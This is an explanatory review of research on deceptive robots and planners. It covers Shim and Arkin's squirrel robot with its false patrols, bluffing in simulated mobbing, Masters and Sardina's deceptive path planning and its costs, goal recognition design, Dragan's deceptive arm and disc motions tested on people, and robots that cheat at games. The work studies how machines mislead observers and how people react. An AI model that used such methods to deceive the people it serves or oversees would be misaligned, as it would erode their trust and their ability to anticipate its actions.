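Shim and Arkin give an example with 10 items in store 1 and one item each in stores 2 and 3. A robot setting out on patrol has an 83% chance (10/12) of going to store 1 and an 8% chance of going to each of the others. From store 2, it has a 91% chance (10/11) of going to store 1 and a 9% chance of going to store 3. From store 1, it is equally likely to go to store 2 or store 3. During a false patrol, the robot chooses between the empty places with equal probability. Shim and Arkin had no data on how squirrels choose.

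The robot also waits one second at a store for each item in it, which makes the full store much more conspicuous. In the example, store 1 receives about 48% of the visits in the long run, since the robot never visits the same store twice in a row. But store 1 accounts for about 90% of the waiting time, because each visit there lasts ten seconds and each visit elsewhere lasts one.

The competitor, a second robot, wanders until it sees the squirrel robot and then measures how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stay exceeds a threshold, the competitor treats the place as a store and goes there to steal. Otherwise it resumes wandering. With a threshold of three seconds, it would detect store 1 in the example but ignore the other two.

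The effect of a false patrol therefore depends on how long the robot waits at the empty places. If it waits for less than the threshold, the competitor learns nothing, and the robot is only hiding the real. If it waits longer, the competitor goes to an empty place, so the robot is also showing the false. The 2012 paper is vague about the length of the wait, describing it only as based on the "inverted probabilities" of the true patrol.

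### How much time the deception bought

Shim and Arkin ran the computer simulation 30 times with the false patrol and 30 times without it, using three stores and three empty places. With the false patrol, the competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a store and begin stealing, about 35% longer than the 7.69 minutes without it (*p* = 0.0009). In the ten runs that the paper lists for each condition, the times ranged from 5.92 to 15 minutes with the false patrol and from 3.13 to 12.03 without. If the times were roughly normally distributed, a run with the false patrol would take longer than a run without it about three times in four.

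The deception delayed the theft but did not prevent it. The competitor could identify a store only by seeing the squirrel robot wait there, so it presumably saw the squirrel robot on a true patrol, either before being noticed or after the squirrel robot had lost sight of it. Such a delay could be useful, and Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that a robot guarding ammunition or supplies could use the trick to gain time until reinforcements arrived.

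The comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from misleading the competitor. In the runs without deception, the robot kept visiting its real stores in full view of the competitor, so staying away from them would also have helped. A third condition, in which the robot drove around without stopping until the competitor left, would have separated the benefit of avoiding the real stores from the benefit of visiting false ones.

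Press coverage made it unclear whether a physical robot had done any of this. IEEE Spectrum described the behaviour as modelled in "a small mobile robot" and then gave the two averages, which come from the simulation. The 2012 paper reports only simulations and leaves robots for future work. Arkin's overview from the same year shows a laboratory layout, but its results also come only from simulation.

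Shim and Arkin described later tests with two Pioneer robots in *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (August 2014). Two blue baskets represented full stores, and three yellow cones marked empty places. The squirrel robot did not forage, and with only two stores it went back and forth between them, so the trials did not use the probability rule for true patrols. In a preliminary test, an operator steered the competitor robot towards the squirrel robot by remote control, and the squirrel robot switched to patrolling the cones, as programmed.

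In the main test, the competitor drove itself. An external camera tracked the squirrel robot and reported a likely store whenever the robot stayed in one place for more than three seconds. Shim and Arkin set time limits from one to ten minutes and made five runs at each limit, both with and without deception. The table gives the number of runs in which the competitor found a real store within the limit.

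| Time limit | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Each limit from 5 to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deception | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Without deception | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Deception made a difference only at the limits of three and four minutes. With five runs per condition, neither difference is statistically significant by itself (an exact test gives *p* = 0.17 and *p* = 0.44). Pooling the two limits gives *p* = 0.03, but that means choosing the limits after seeing where the difference appeared.

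Shim and Arkin instead fitted a curve to each row and concluded that the robot protected its stores for longer when it used deception. The two printed equations seem to be swapped, because each fits the other condition's data and matches the convergence rate printed for that condition. When they are switched back, the number of thefts approaches five about half as fast under deception, which supports the conclusion. The trials show an effect in the same direction as the simulation and show that the trigger works on real hardware, but there are too few of them to estimate the size of the effect.

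### When a weak bird should bluff

Arkin's group also studied deception in which a weak individual pretends to be strong. *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Davis, 2012) presents simulations based on the Arabian babbler, a bird of the Israeli desert. Babblers sometimes gather to harass a predator, which biologists call mobbing. If the harassment is strong enough, the predator leaves.

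Zahavi and Zahavi used the handicap principle to explain why animals' signals are usually honest, and mobbing was one of its original examples. A signal is reliable if it burdens the sender so much that only a strong animal can send it. A bird that approaches a predator shows that it is fit enough to escape an attack. A weak bird that joins the mob sends the same signal falsely, and is likely to be caught if the predator attacks. In the original version of the principle, a large enough burden keeps every signal honest. Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that the system can remain stable with some bluffing. The intuition is that a predator still does well to take a mob seriously if most of its birds are as fit as they look.

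Davis and Arkin used this version to ask when a weak bird should join the mob. Arkin reports that bluffing was the best strategy when the bluffers brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make the predator flee, in which case it attacked no birds. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate, because the penalty for bluffing was high. When Davis and Arkin reduced that penalty, some bluffing could lower the death rate even when the predator attacked.

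The value of a weak bird's bluff depends on what the other birds do. Suppose a predator flees from any mob of six or more, and four strong birds are already harassing it. If two weak birds join, the mob reaches six and the predator leaves. If only one joins, the mob has only five birds, and the predator can attack a group that now includes an easy victim.

Arkin suggests a military use, in which a threatened robot pretends it can fight when it can't. A robot that relied on the mobbing result would need to know how many allies it had and how large a group would make the enemy withdraw, and a small error in either could leave it exposed. The published findings come from simulations. Arkin wrote in 2012 that the group was still transferring them to robots, though Georgia Tech mentioned a "demo" in a news release.

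### Deception without an observer model

The squirrel robot's deceptive behaviour needs only a trigger and a rule. When the robot detects the orange marking that identifies its competitor, it changes the list of places it visits. It has no variable for the competitor's beliefs, where the competitor will search or whether the competitor has been fooled. IEEE Spectrum introduced the robot by explaining that deception depends on understanding how someone else is thinking, which describes Wagner and Arkin's hider fairly well but not the squirrel robot.

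Shim and Arkin note that deception in higher primates appears to involve theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Their robot shows that deception can occur without it, at least under Bond and Robinson's definition, which requires only a false signal and a benefit.

The robot still depends on facts about its competitor. The false patrol can draw the competitor to an empty place only because the competitor treats a long stop as a sign of a store. Shim and Arkin knew this because they programmed both robots, and they built the knowledge into the deceiving robot's rule. The observer model is therefore implicit, as it is for the grasshopper, and the robot can't revise it.

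A rule that reproduces an animal's behaviour also doesn't show how the animal itself produces it. Western scrub-jays hide worms and later move more of them if another bird was watching. Some researchers take this as a sign that the jays understand what the onlooker knows, but *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (2012) reproduced the pattern with simulated birds that had no such understanding. The simulated birds hide more food when they are stressed, for example by a dominant onlooker or by the belief that food has gone missing. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (2013) tested this explanation on real jays by staging thefts, and rejected it. That result counts against stress as the mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the jays understand what an onlooker knows, since they could be following a different rule.

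The squirrel robot follows a fixed rule, so it needs no outcome matrix, no list of its opponent's sensors and no probability estimates for each false signal. But it cannot detect that the deception has failed. It would repeat the same false patrol for a competitor that had already searched every empty place. And because the deception starts only when the robot detects a competitor, a hidden competitor would see the normal patrol, with its long waits at the fullest store.

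## How can a route hide its destination?

Unlike the squirrel robot, the route planner that Masters and Sardina described in 2017 predicts what its observer will believe. It applies the cost-difference formula to every place on the map and uses the results to choose a route. In their example, a convoy has five possible destinations. The enemy controller will eventually see where it stops, so the convoy can only try to hide its destination, without driving much farther than necessary, until the controller has too little time left to send an assassin ahead.

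### Truthful and deceptive steps

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer, seeing the agent there, would consider the true goal more likely than any other candidate. Any other step is deceptive, including one where the true goal ties for most likely. If the observer initially considers all the goals equally likely, every route begins with a deceptive step. Every route also ends with a truthful one, because the observer sees the agent arrive and stay. So each route has a last deceptive point, after which the true goal is always the observer's best guess.

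A route may also reveal its goal early and then conceal it again. Masters and Sardina call such a route weakly deceptive, and call a route strongly deceptive only if it has no truthful steps before its last deceptive point. The difference matters to the convoy because a controller who acts during an early truthful stretch will send the assassin to the convoy's real destination. Masters and Sardina measure this difference by a route's density, which is 1 divided by its number of truthful steps.

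The definition is crude in one respect, since it depends only on which goal is most probable and not on the size of the gap. Suppose the true destination has a probability of 24% and each of the other four has 19%. The step counts as truthful, yet a controller who guessed the most probable destination would be wrong about three times in four. Measuring the gap in probability would capture this, but Masters and Sardina left most of that to later work.

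### Deceiving further, not longer

Counting steps from the start is a poor way to compare last deceptive points. Suppose one route stays deceptive until step 312 and then needs 200 more steps to reach the goal, while another stays deceptive until step 203 and then needs only 10. The first deception lasts longer, but it leaves the controller 200 steps to act. An agent could even postpone its last deceptive point indefinitely by circling a decoy, without getting closer to its goal.

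Masters and Sardina therefore ignore how far the agent has travelled and measure path completion, which is how much closer it has come to the true goal:

completion(*n*) = cost(*s*, *g*) − cost(*n*, *g*)

Here *s* is the start, *g* is the true goal and *n* is the agent's current position. If the goal is 250 steps from the start and both agents head straight for it after their last deceptive points, those points have completions of 50 and 240. Masters and Sardina compare this to a project plan, where progress depends on how much work is left, not on how much effort was wasted. They call a high completion deceiving "further", as opposed to "longer".

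### How close to the goal can deception last?

The layout of the map limits how far any route can deceive. Take a single decoy, and let *a* be the cost from the start to the true goal, *b* the cost from the start to the decoy, and *c* the cost between the two goals. Now put the agent on a shortest route between the goals, β steps from the true one and therefore *c* − β steps from the decoy. The observer finds the two equally likely when their cost differences are equal:

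β − *a* = (*c* − β) − *b*

β = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2

If the real goal and the decoy are each 10 steps from the start and 8 steps from each other, β is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4, so the agent can hide its goal until it is 4 steps away. If the decoy is 14 steps from the start and the other distances stay the same, β is (8 + 10 − 14)/2 = 2.

The more distant decoy gives better cover because the observer judges each goal by how much closer the agent has come to it. If the agent starts 10 steps from the true goal and 14 from the decoy, then when it is 2 steps from the true goal and 6 from the decoy, it has come 8 steps closer to both.

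No other place on the map allows the agent to get closer before this decoy stops working. If the agent is *d* steps from the true goal, the decoy must be at least *c* − *d* steps away, since otherwise there would be a shortcut between the two goals. The decoy's cost difference is therefore at least *c* − *d* − *b*, while that of the true goal is *d* − *a*. Whenever *d* is less than β, the true goal has the lower cost difference and is likelier. (This assumes that a journey costs the same in both directions, so one-way streets could break the rule.)

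Each decoy has its own β. The convoy needs only one wrong destination that looks at least as likely as the true one, so the smallest β determines how close it can get to its goal while still deceiving an observer. Masters and Sardina call this smallest β the radius of maximum probability. Within that radius, the true goal looks more likely than every decoy, so no step can deceive. Liu and colleagues note that the agent should then head straight for its goal.

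The decoy nearest the true goal isn't always the best one. If the true goal is 10 steps from the start, a decoy 8 steps from the true goal and 10 from the start gives a β of 4, while a decoy 12 steps from the true goal and 18 from the start gives a β of 2.

In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), Masters and Sardina work through two extreme layouts. In one, the true goal lies on the shortest route to the decoy, so the radius is 0 and the agent can hide its destination until it stops. In the other, the goals lie in opposite directions from the start, so the radius is the distance from the start to the true goal. The agent can still feint towards the decoy, but it can't get closer to the true goal while the deception lasts.

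The same article shows how a defender could use the radius. In its example, goal R is 8 steps from the start, goal L is 11, and the two goals are 9 steps apart. The radius is 3 steps for R and 6 for L, so a guard protecting either place can watch the access points at that distance. Anyone travelling honestly who comes closer is most probably heading there. The calculation requires no probabilities and few route searches. For one of the convoy's five destinations, it takes nine searches, five from the start and four from that destination to the others.

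Outside the radius, the true goal may or may not be the likeliest. On one of the article's grids, it is the likeliest at a place about 10 steps away but not at another place only 4 steps away. To reach the limit, a deceiver therefore has to pass through the tipping point, which is β steps from the true goal on a shortest route to the best decoy. If the map has no location at exactly that distance, the planner uses the next one farther from the true goal.

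### Four ways to plan the route

Masters and Sardina proposed four strategies, all of which pass through the tipping point and then go straight to the goal. To see how they differ, take the layout in which the true goal is 10 steps from the start, the decoy is 14, and the two goals are 8 steps apart. Suppose the ground is open, so the agent can travel in straight lines.

In a **decoy visit**, the agent takes the shortest route to the decoy and then turns towards the true goal. Every step up to the tipping point is deceptive, but the journey takes 22 steps (14 to the decoy and 8 more to the goal), more than twice the shortest possible.

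The **direct route** goes straight to the tipping point and takes about 12.6 steps in total, but it gives the goal away early. Halfway to the tipping point, the agent is 4.9 steps from the true goal and 9.4 from the decoy, so the cost differences are −5.1 and −4.6. With the exponential weights used earlier, the true goal has a probability of 62%. In this layout, the true goal is more probable than the decoy from the start until the tipping point, where the two become equally probable.

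**Biased route.** Route-finding programs usually favour places with a low estimated remaining distance. Masters and Sardina multiply that estimate by a constant greater than 1 for places nearer to the true goal than to the decoy, which pushes the route towards the decoy. The correction is rough because the observer compares progress towards each goal, not distance from it. In this layout, a place 5 steps from the true goal and 8 from the decoy is deceptive (the differences are −5 and −6), yet the bias steers the agent away from it.

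**Pruned search.** The program looks for the shortest route to the tipping point, discarding every truthful place. On open ground, the route curves gently towards the decoy and keeps the two goals equally likely to an observer. It takes about 12.7 steps, barely more than the direct route. Masters and Sardina point out that a fully deceptive route needn't ramble or loop.

The decoy visit and the pruned search are both strongly deceptive, but they leave the observer with very different beliefs. When the agent reaches the decoy, a naive observer is more than 99.99% sure that the decoy is the goal, and the controller sends the assassin to the wrong place. On the pruned search's curve, the observer gives each goal 50%, so a controller who guesses will be right half the time. The curve is much shorter than the decoy visit, but it only makes the observer uncertain, because a search for the shortest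 deceptive route can stop at a tie, which already counts as deceptive.

### The price on game maps

Masters and Sardina compared the strategies on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three candidate goals at random locations to each problem. They cut every route off at the radius and checked at intervals whether it was still deceptive. The table shows the percentage of routes that were deceptive at each stage on the way to the radius.

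| Route | Average cost | Planning time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 0.208 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy visit | 375.2 | 1.378 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct route | 245.2 | 1.997 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Biased route | 245.6 | 1.924 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned search | 248.7 | 1,423.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

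Routes that stayed deceptive all the way to the radius were about 15% longer than the shortest path with the pruned search, and 74% longer with the decoy visit. The direct route was only slightly shorter than the pruned search's route, and about a quarter of direct routes were revealing the goal halfway to the radius. The biased route did no better overall. For both the direct and biased routes, the share that were deceptive rose again near the end, which fits the open-ground example, where the decoy becomes as likely as the real goal only at the tipping point.

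Even the shortest paths were still deceptive halfway to the radius in 40% of the problems. A traveller can hide a destination by accident when the best route to it is also a good route to somewhere else.

The two rows of 100% follow from the strategies' design, because the pruned search discards truthful places and the decoy visit can't produce any before the tipping point. So the test mainly shows how much distance the deception adds. It doesn't show how much warning the observer would get, because Masters and Sardina don't report the radius. If it were 100 steps, a convoy that deceived perfectly up to that point would still have to travel almost half the average shortest distance with its destination apparent.

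Planning with the pruned search took about 6,800 times as long as planning the shortest path. The paper gives no unit, but if the times are in seconds, the average was about 24 minutes. Masters and Sardina explain that their program checked during the search whether each place was deceptive, and that calculating a probability map in advance would close most of the gap. This seems right, because a single search outward from each candidate goal can find its distance from every place on the map, and the formula uses only those distances.

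### Why a person sees through the decoy visit

These results hold for a naive observer who sees the whole route and initially considers every goal equally likely.

The radius changes if the observer initially expects one goal more than the other. In the layout where it is 4 steps, it grows to about 5.2 steps, with the same exponential weights, if the observer initially thinks the true goal is ten times as likely as the decoy. If the expectation is strong enough, the start itself is inside the radius, as Masters and Sardina note in the 2019 article, and the observer favours the true goal from the beginning.

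The program's naivety matters most when the agent visits the decoy. A person who sees the convoy reach the decoy and drive on can immediately rule that destination out, but the formula can't because it uses only the start and the agent's current position. In the layout with the decoy 14 steps from the start, an agent one step beyond the decoy is 7 steps from the true goal. The cost differences are −13 for the decoy and −3 for the true goal, so the program still gives the decoy a probability above 99.99%. It continues to favour the decoy until the tipping point, 2 steps from the true goal.

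If a person rules out the decoy when the convoy passes it, the deception ends at step 2 of 10, which gives them 8 steps' warning. The program would have put the end at step 8, leaving only 2 steps' warning. With five destinations, the person would still have four to choose from, but the convoy would have travelled most of its extra distance for a deception that ended early. Masters and Sardina expected the direct route to fool a person for longer, though they didn't test this on people.

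*Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) retested the four strategies with a goal-recognition program that takes more of the route's history into account. The decoy visit was the most deceptive in the first half of the journey, but its performance fell faster than any other strategy's once the agent left the decoy. The pruned search was the most deceptive overall. These results support the prediction about people, although the observer was still a program.

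Xu and colleagues also criticised relying on a single tipping point, because it takes account of only one decoy. They describe that decoy as the one closest to the true goal, but Masters and Sardina's formula uses the decoy with the smallest β, which can be a different one. Their broader criticism is fair, since a route planned through one tipping point may miss chances to use the other decoys.

Their alternative gives the agent a fixed distance allowance and searches for the route with the most deception along its whole length. They scored each place by how much more likely a wrong goal looks than the real one (showing the false), by how uncertain the observer is (hiding the real), and by an equal mixture of the two. When the allowance equalled the length of the direct route, the mixture beat the pruned search at every number of candidate goals tried, from two to five. Showing the false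 beat the pruned search with two goals and did about as well with more.

Hiding the real became more effective as the number of candidate goals rose. The recogniser's accuracy score fell from 0.8 with two goals to below 0.5 with five. Part of that drop may be because guessing among five goals is harder, although the score for shortest paths stayed high.

The method adds up deception over the distance travelled, so it rewards deceiving for longer as well as deceiving further. When Xu and colleagues gave the agent a generous allowance, some routes looped. That may suit a convoy with fuel to spare, but a person watching a vehicle drive in circles would probably suspect something.

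Some recent planners keep the trusting observer and extend other parts of the problem. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) covers several agents that replan as they move, with a passive observer that expects each of them to take the best path. Other planners drop that assumption. For example, the observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can learn from one journey to the next.

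### Changing the map to expose the goal

An observer who controls the environment can also change it so that an agent's goal becomes clear sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced this problem in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014) with the example of an airport hall. Passengers enter at one point and walk to either the domestic or the international gates, and security staff want to know as early as possible which gates each passenger is heading for. Shortest routes to both sets of gates can begin with the same 4 steps straight ahead, so a passenger can walk that far before having to turn left or right and reveal the destination.

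Keren and colleagues call this number the worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route before its goal becomes clear. A single barrier in front of the entrance reduces it from 4 to 0, because every passenger now has to turn immediately. The barrier doesn't lengthen the shortest route to either gate, a condition Keren and colleagues set so that passengers wouldn't suffer for the sake of surveillance.

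A planning program calculates the worst-case distinctiveness by guiding two imaginary agents from the same starting point, one to each goal. Each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step, so the plan with the lowest total keeps them together as long as possible. The total reduction is always less than one step, so neither agent gains by leaving a shortest route. The point where they separate gives the worst-case distinctiveness.

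A traveller willing to take a detour can defeat the single barrier. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) describes passengers who may take up to two steps more than necessary, either carelessly or by deliberately following a route to the other gate. In the original hall, such a passenger can take up to 6 steps unrecognised, and the single barrier no longer reduces that number. Three barriers bring it back to 0. Gaps in surveillance also help the traveller. In a version of the hall with missing sensors, a passenger can take one step unrecognised despite the barrier, until the staff add a sensor beside the entrance.

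Worst case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps an agent can take in a given layout before its goal becomes clear. It resembles the last deceptive point, but applies to the whole layout rather than one route. The number would have no upper limit if agents could take unlimited detours, so Keren and colleagues cap the detour. Path completion makes a cap unnecessary.

People don't always take the shortest route, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a machine learning model to predict the worst-case distinctiveness of a layout for a given pattern of behaviour, then used it to search for better layouts. In experiments with human participants, the method produced layouts that made people's goals easier to recognise.

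But making goals show sooner can also help a deceiver, as Masters and Sardina point out. In the airport hall with one barrier, a trusting observer infers the passenger's destination from the first turn. A passenger with time to spare can therefore plant a false belief immediately by turning the wrong way, whereas in the open hall the first few steps would not have suggested any destination. Designers can instead help people or machines hide their destinations for as long as possible, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes this aim, called goal privacy, among the purposes of a redesign.

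## Can a robot's movements fool people, and how do people react?

Masters and Sardina predicted how their routes would mislead a person but tested them only against a program. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, at Carnegie Mellon University, had already begun testing deceptive movement on people. *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) describes seven of their studies and extends their conference paper, *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). Four studies use a disc that moves across a screen towards one of several possible goals, and two use a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles on a table.

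### How people draw a deceptive path

In the first study, six members of the public and a senior animation designer drew paths for a disc on a screen. The disc had no face or eyes, so it could deceive only by how it moved. For each layout, they first drew the path they would normally expect, which was always a straight line to the goal, and then one that would mislead an onlooker.

In the layouts with two goals, 67% of the deceptive paths were exaggerated. The disc headed conspicuously toward the wrong goal, often circled it, and turned to the real one late. Some participants described the circling as hovering. Another 14% switched back and forth between the two goals, 7% went straight to the wrong goal and then on to the real one, and 5% stayed ambiguous, keeping between the goals for as long as possible. A few did something else, such as moving as if the robot were broken.

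With six people and nine two-goal layouts, 5% is about three drawings. The participants also changed strategy between layouts because they wanted to try something new. So the percentages show which ideas came to mind most easily, and are only indirect evidence of which ones people thought would work.

The animator's disc slid sideways until it lined up with the decoy, moved towards it, and swerved away just before reaching it. He also drew an ambiguous version but considered it less deceptive, because the first path would make an observer believe in the wrong goal for longer and with more confidence.

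People disagreed about how fast the disc should move. Most wanted it to dart to its goal at the end, before anyone could react. Others thought fast movement looks deliberate, and that a slow disc would seem unsure where it was going.

### Bending a path to change a guess

To produce such paths automatically, a robot needs an observer model. Dragan and colleagues assume a naive observer, who expects the robot to move efficiently. Write *S* for the start, *Q* for the robot's current position, and *V*(*Q*, *G*) for the lowest cost of getting from *Q* to a goal *G*. The probability that the observer assigns to *G* is then

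P(*G* | path so far) = (1/*Z*) × P(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

Here *C* is the cost of the path so far, P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed at the start, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *C* is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving the cost difference that Masters and Sardina later used to rank destinations on a map.

Dragan and colleagues calculate the cost of a movement by adding up the square of the robot's speed over its duration, so the cost of reaching a goal in a fixed time grows with the square of its distance. Suppose the bottles stand one unit to the left and one unit to the right of a centre line, the robot starts on that line, and the cost of reaching a bottle is half the squared distance. When the hand is *x* units left of the line, the odds in favour of the left bottle are *e*²ˣ to 1. The left bottle therefore has a probability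 of 88% when the hand is in line with it (*x* = 1) and 98% when the hand is one unit beyond it (*x* = 2). How far forward the hand has moved doesn't affect the odds, because it changes the cost of reaching both bottles equally. The program exaggerates the movement because overshooting to the left makes the left bottle look even more likely to be the goal.

Masters and Sardina classify each step as deceptive or truthful. Dragan and colleagues instead add up the true goal's probability over the whole movement and look for the path *ξ* that makes the total as small as possible:

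minimise over *ξ*: ∫ P(*G*true | path up to time *t*) d*t*

Each of the strategies that people drew corresponds to a different objective on the same observer model.

| Strategy | What the program aims for | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | The decoy looks as likely as possible throughout | Maximise ∫ P(decoy) d*t* |
| Switching | The decoy looks likely for the first quarter of the time, the true goal for the second, and so on in turn | Maximise ∫ P(*σ*(*t*)) d*t*, where *σ*(*t*) is the goal to promote at time *t* |
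| Staying ambiguous | The two goals look equally likely | Minimise ∫ abs[P(true) − P(decoy)] d*t* |

With two goals, exaggerating is the same as the basic objective, because lowering the probability of one goal raises that of the other. With three or more goals, the program also has to choose a decoy. In Whaley and Bell's terms, exaggerating shows the false and staying ambiguous hides the real. Switching also hides the real, by confusing the observer.

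To find the path, the program starts with a straight line to the true goal and repeatedly bends it a little in the direction that most improves the total. It spreads each change along the whole path, which keeps the movement smooth but rules out sharp turns like the animator's swerve. The program also ignores timing, although the people who drew paths thought it mattered.

### Legible motion, the honest counterpart

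The model came from work on robots that make their intentions clear. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what a person expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which lets a person work out the goal quickly. Reaching straight for one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable but not very legible, because for most of the way the hand could be going to either. Curving away from the other bottle makes the goal clear sooner, but fewer people would expect that path.

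A legible path maximises the probability of the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the movement:

legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(*G*true | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) shrinks as time passes. Apart from this weighting, the deceptive robot minimises what the legible robot maximises. A sweep to the left is therefore legible if the robot takes the left bottle and deceptive if it turns at the last moment and takes the right one.

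The observer model behind both kinds of motion has a weakness. Its formula always gives a higher score for moving further out, as the example with the bottles shows. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a program maximising legibility can, in some layouts, make a path arbitrarily strange. A person watching such a path may stop comparing goals and conclude that the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the path's total cost. Their earlier paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), reports that legibility improved within the limit, but that beyond it people became less confident about what the robot was doing.

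They also compared legible and predictable paths in a test with 432 people recruited online, using a disc, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped a video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards fast and correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would score about 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of path was statistically significant but small.

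Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. The straight path scored higher for the disc and the human arm, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. An observer model that assumes everyone has the same idea of an efficient movement is therefore less well supported for a robot arm than for a disc.

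### Did the paths fool anyone?

Dragan and colleagues next showed online viewers clips of the disc and asked which goal it was heading for and how sure they were. The 234 viewers whose answers counted each saw one clip of a single path, cut off near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. The four paths were the program's exaggerated path, the animator's path, a participant's hovering path and a straight line.

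All three deceptive paths fooled more people than the straight line, with one exception. By the last cut-off, 65% of viewers had identified the real goal from the program's path, because its smooth curve was already bending towards it. The animator's path fooled fewer people at the start, when some viewers thought its sideways slide was the disc veering back towards the real goal. The hovering path, drawn by someone with no training, was the best at hiding the real goal until late.

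The paper concludes that the program performs on a par with the expert animator, which slightly overstates the evidence. Each condition had about 20 viewers, so each percentage is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. A test of whether the program's and the animator's paths were equivalent to within 10 points fell just short of the usual standard for significance (*p* = 0.07).

The evidence comparing the strategies is stronger. In a study with 313 viewers and six cut-off points, exaggerating deceived the most people, followed by staying ambiguous and then switching. Each difference was highly significant. The model had correctly predicted that exaggerating would work best, because exaggerating keeps the true goal's probability lowest throughout.

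About half of the viewers of the ambiguous path guessed correctly, no better than chance. But many were confident that the disc was "clearly" going to one side when it was moving straight up the middle, so a path designed only to withhold information still gave some people a false belief. Some viewers of the switching path went by the disc's latest movement and others by which side it had spent more time on, and the model has neither rule.

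For the robot arm, 120 online participants judged either a deceptive or a direct reach at three cut-off points. The deceptive reach fooled far more people. Based on the published statistics, the choice of path accounted for more than half of the variation in whether people guessed correctly. Several participants reasoned much like the naive observer, commenting that the first movement would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. When the arm finally turned, some explained the turn away. One thought the jerk to the left was an adjustment to help the arm move right. A few guessed correctly from the start, but based on mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

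Dragan and colleagues then recorded six people as they tried to deceive with their own arms. Three exaggerated towards the wrong object, much as the program does. One reached for it in the ordinary way, explaining that in a game an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspicious. Jian's participants had the same worry about the routes they drew. In the online studies this cost nothing, because each viewer saw a single clip and had no reason to expect a trick. (Exaggeration loses its advantage when people face it repeatedly, as the seventh study found.)

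### The bottle game

In the sixth study, 12 people each played a game across a table from the robot. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to work out which one and grab it before the robot did, scoring more for being faster. In two practice rounds, the robot moved directly to each bottle in turn. It then played one round with a deceptive reach.

Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three thought the arm had needed to move that way, for example to stretch out, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. The paper counts these two as considering the deception unintentional, although they may have attributed the intention to the programmer instead of the robot. The programmers had specified the aim, and the program had computed the movement.

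People seem willing to say that a robot lies. Kneer, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, tested whether they would and reports "a resounding yes". A movement is more ambiguous than a false statement, because a robot's arm can swing the wrong way for purely mechanical reasons.

The players rated the robot on seven-point scales before and after the deceptive round. Their ratings of it as an adversary rose (*p* < 0.001) and their trust in it fell (*p* < 0.01). They also found it more engaging (*p* = 0.03), but that result is not significant after correcting for testing four ratings. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant, though the paper's closing discussion lists it among the significant gains.

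One player who thought the deception was deliberate still trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less even though it had played fairly, since they now knew it could trick them.

The study was small and had no comparison group, so some ratings might also have changed after a third honest round, as the players got used to the game. However, two larger studies from 2021 had similar results. In an experiment with 60 people, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee found that deceptive paths made a robot seem more intelligent and entertaining but less trustworthy. In a study with 78 people, De Oliveira and colleagues found that a robot opponent was more fun to play against when it made feints, and that people more often believed it wanted to win.

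### Robots that cheat and tease

Both of those experiments appear in a 2025 systematic review, *Deception in HRI and its Implications* by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (HRI stands for human–robot interaction). It covers 16 studies of how people respond to deceptive robots. One study supplied 1,565 of the 2,663 participants, and some of the others had only 14. The reviewers did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They also warn that journals may not have published studies that found no effect.

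In the oldest experiment in the review, from 2010, Short and colleagues had 73 students play rock-paper-scissors with a robot that sometimes cheated, either by changing its hand after seeing the student's or by announcing the wrong result. Students who saw it change its hand called this cheating and described the robot as acting deliberately, while those who heard a wrong result mostly took it for a mistake. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging than honest play, but students judged the robot's character more harshly when it changed its hand.

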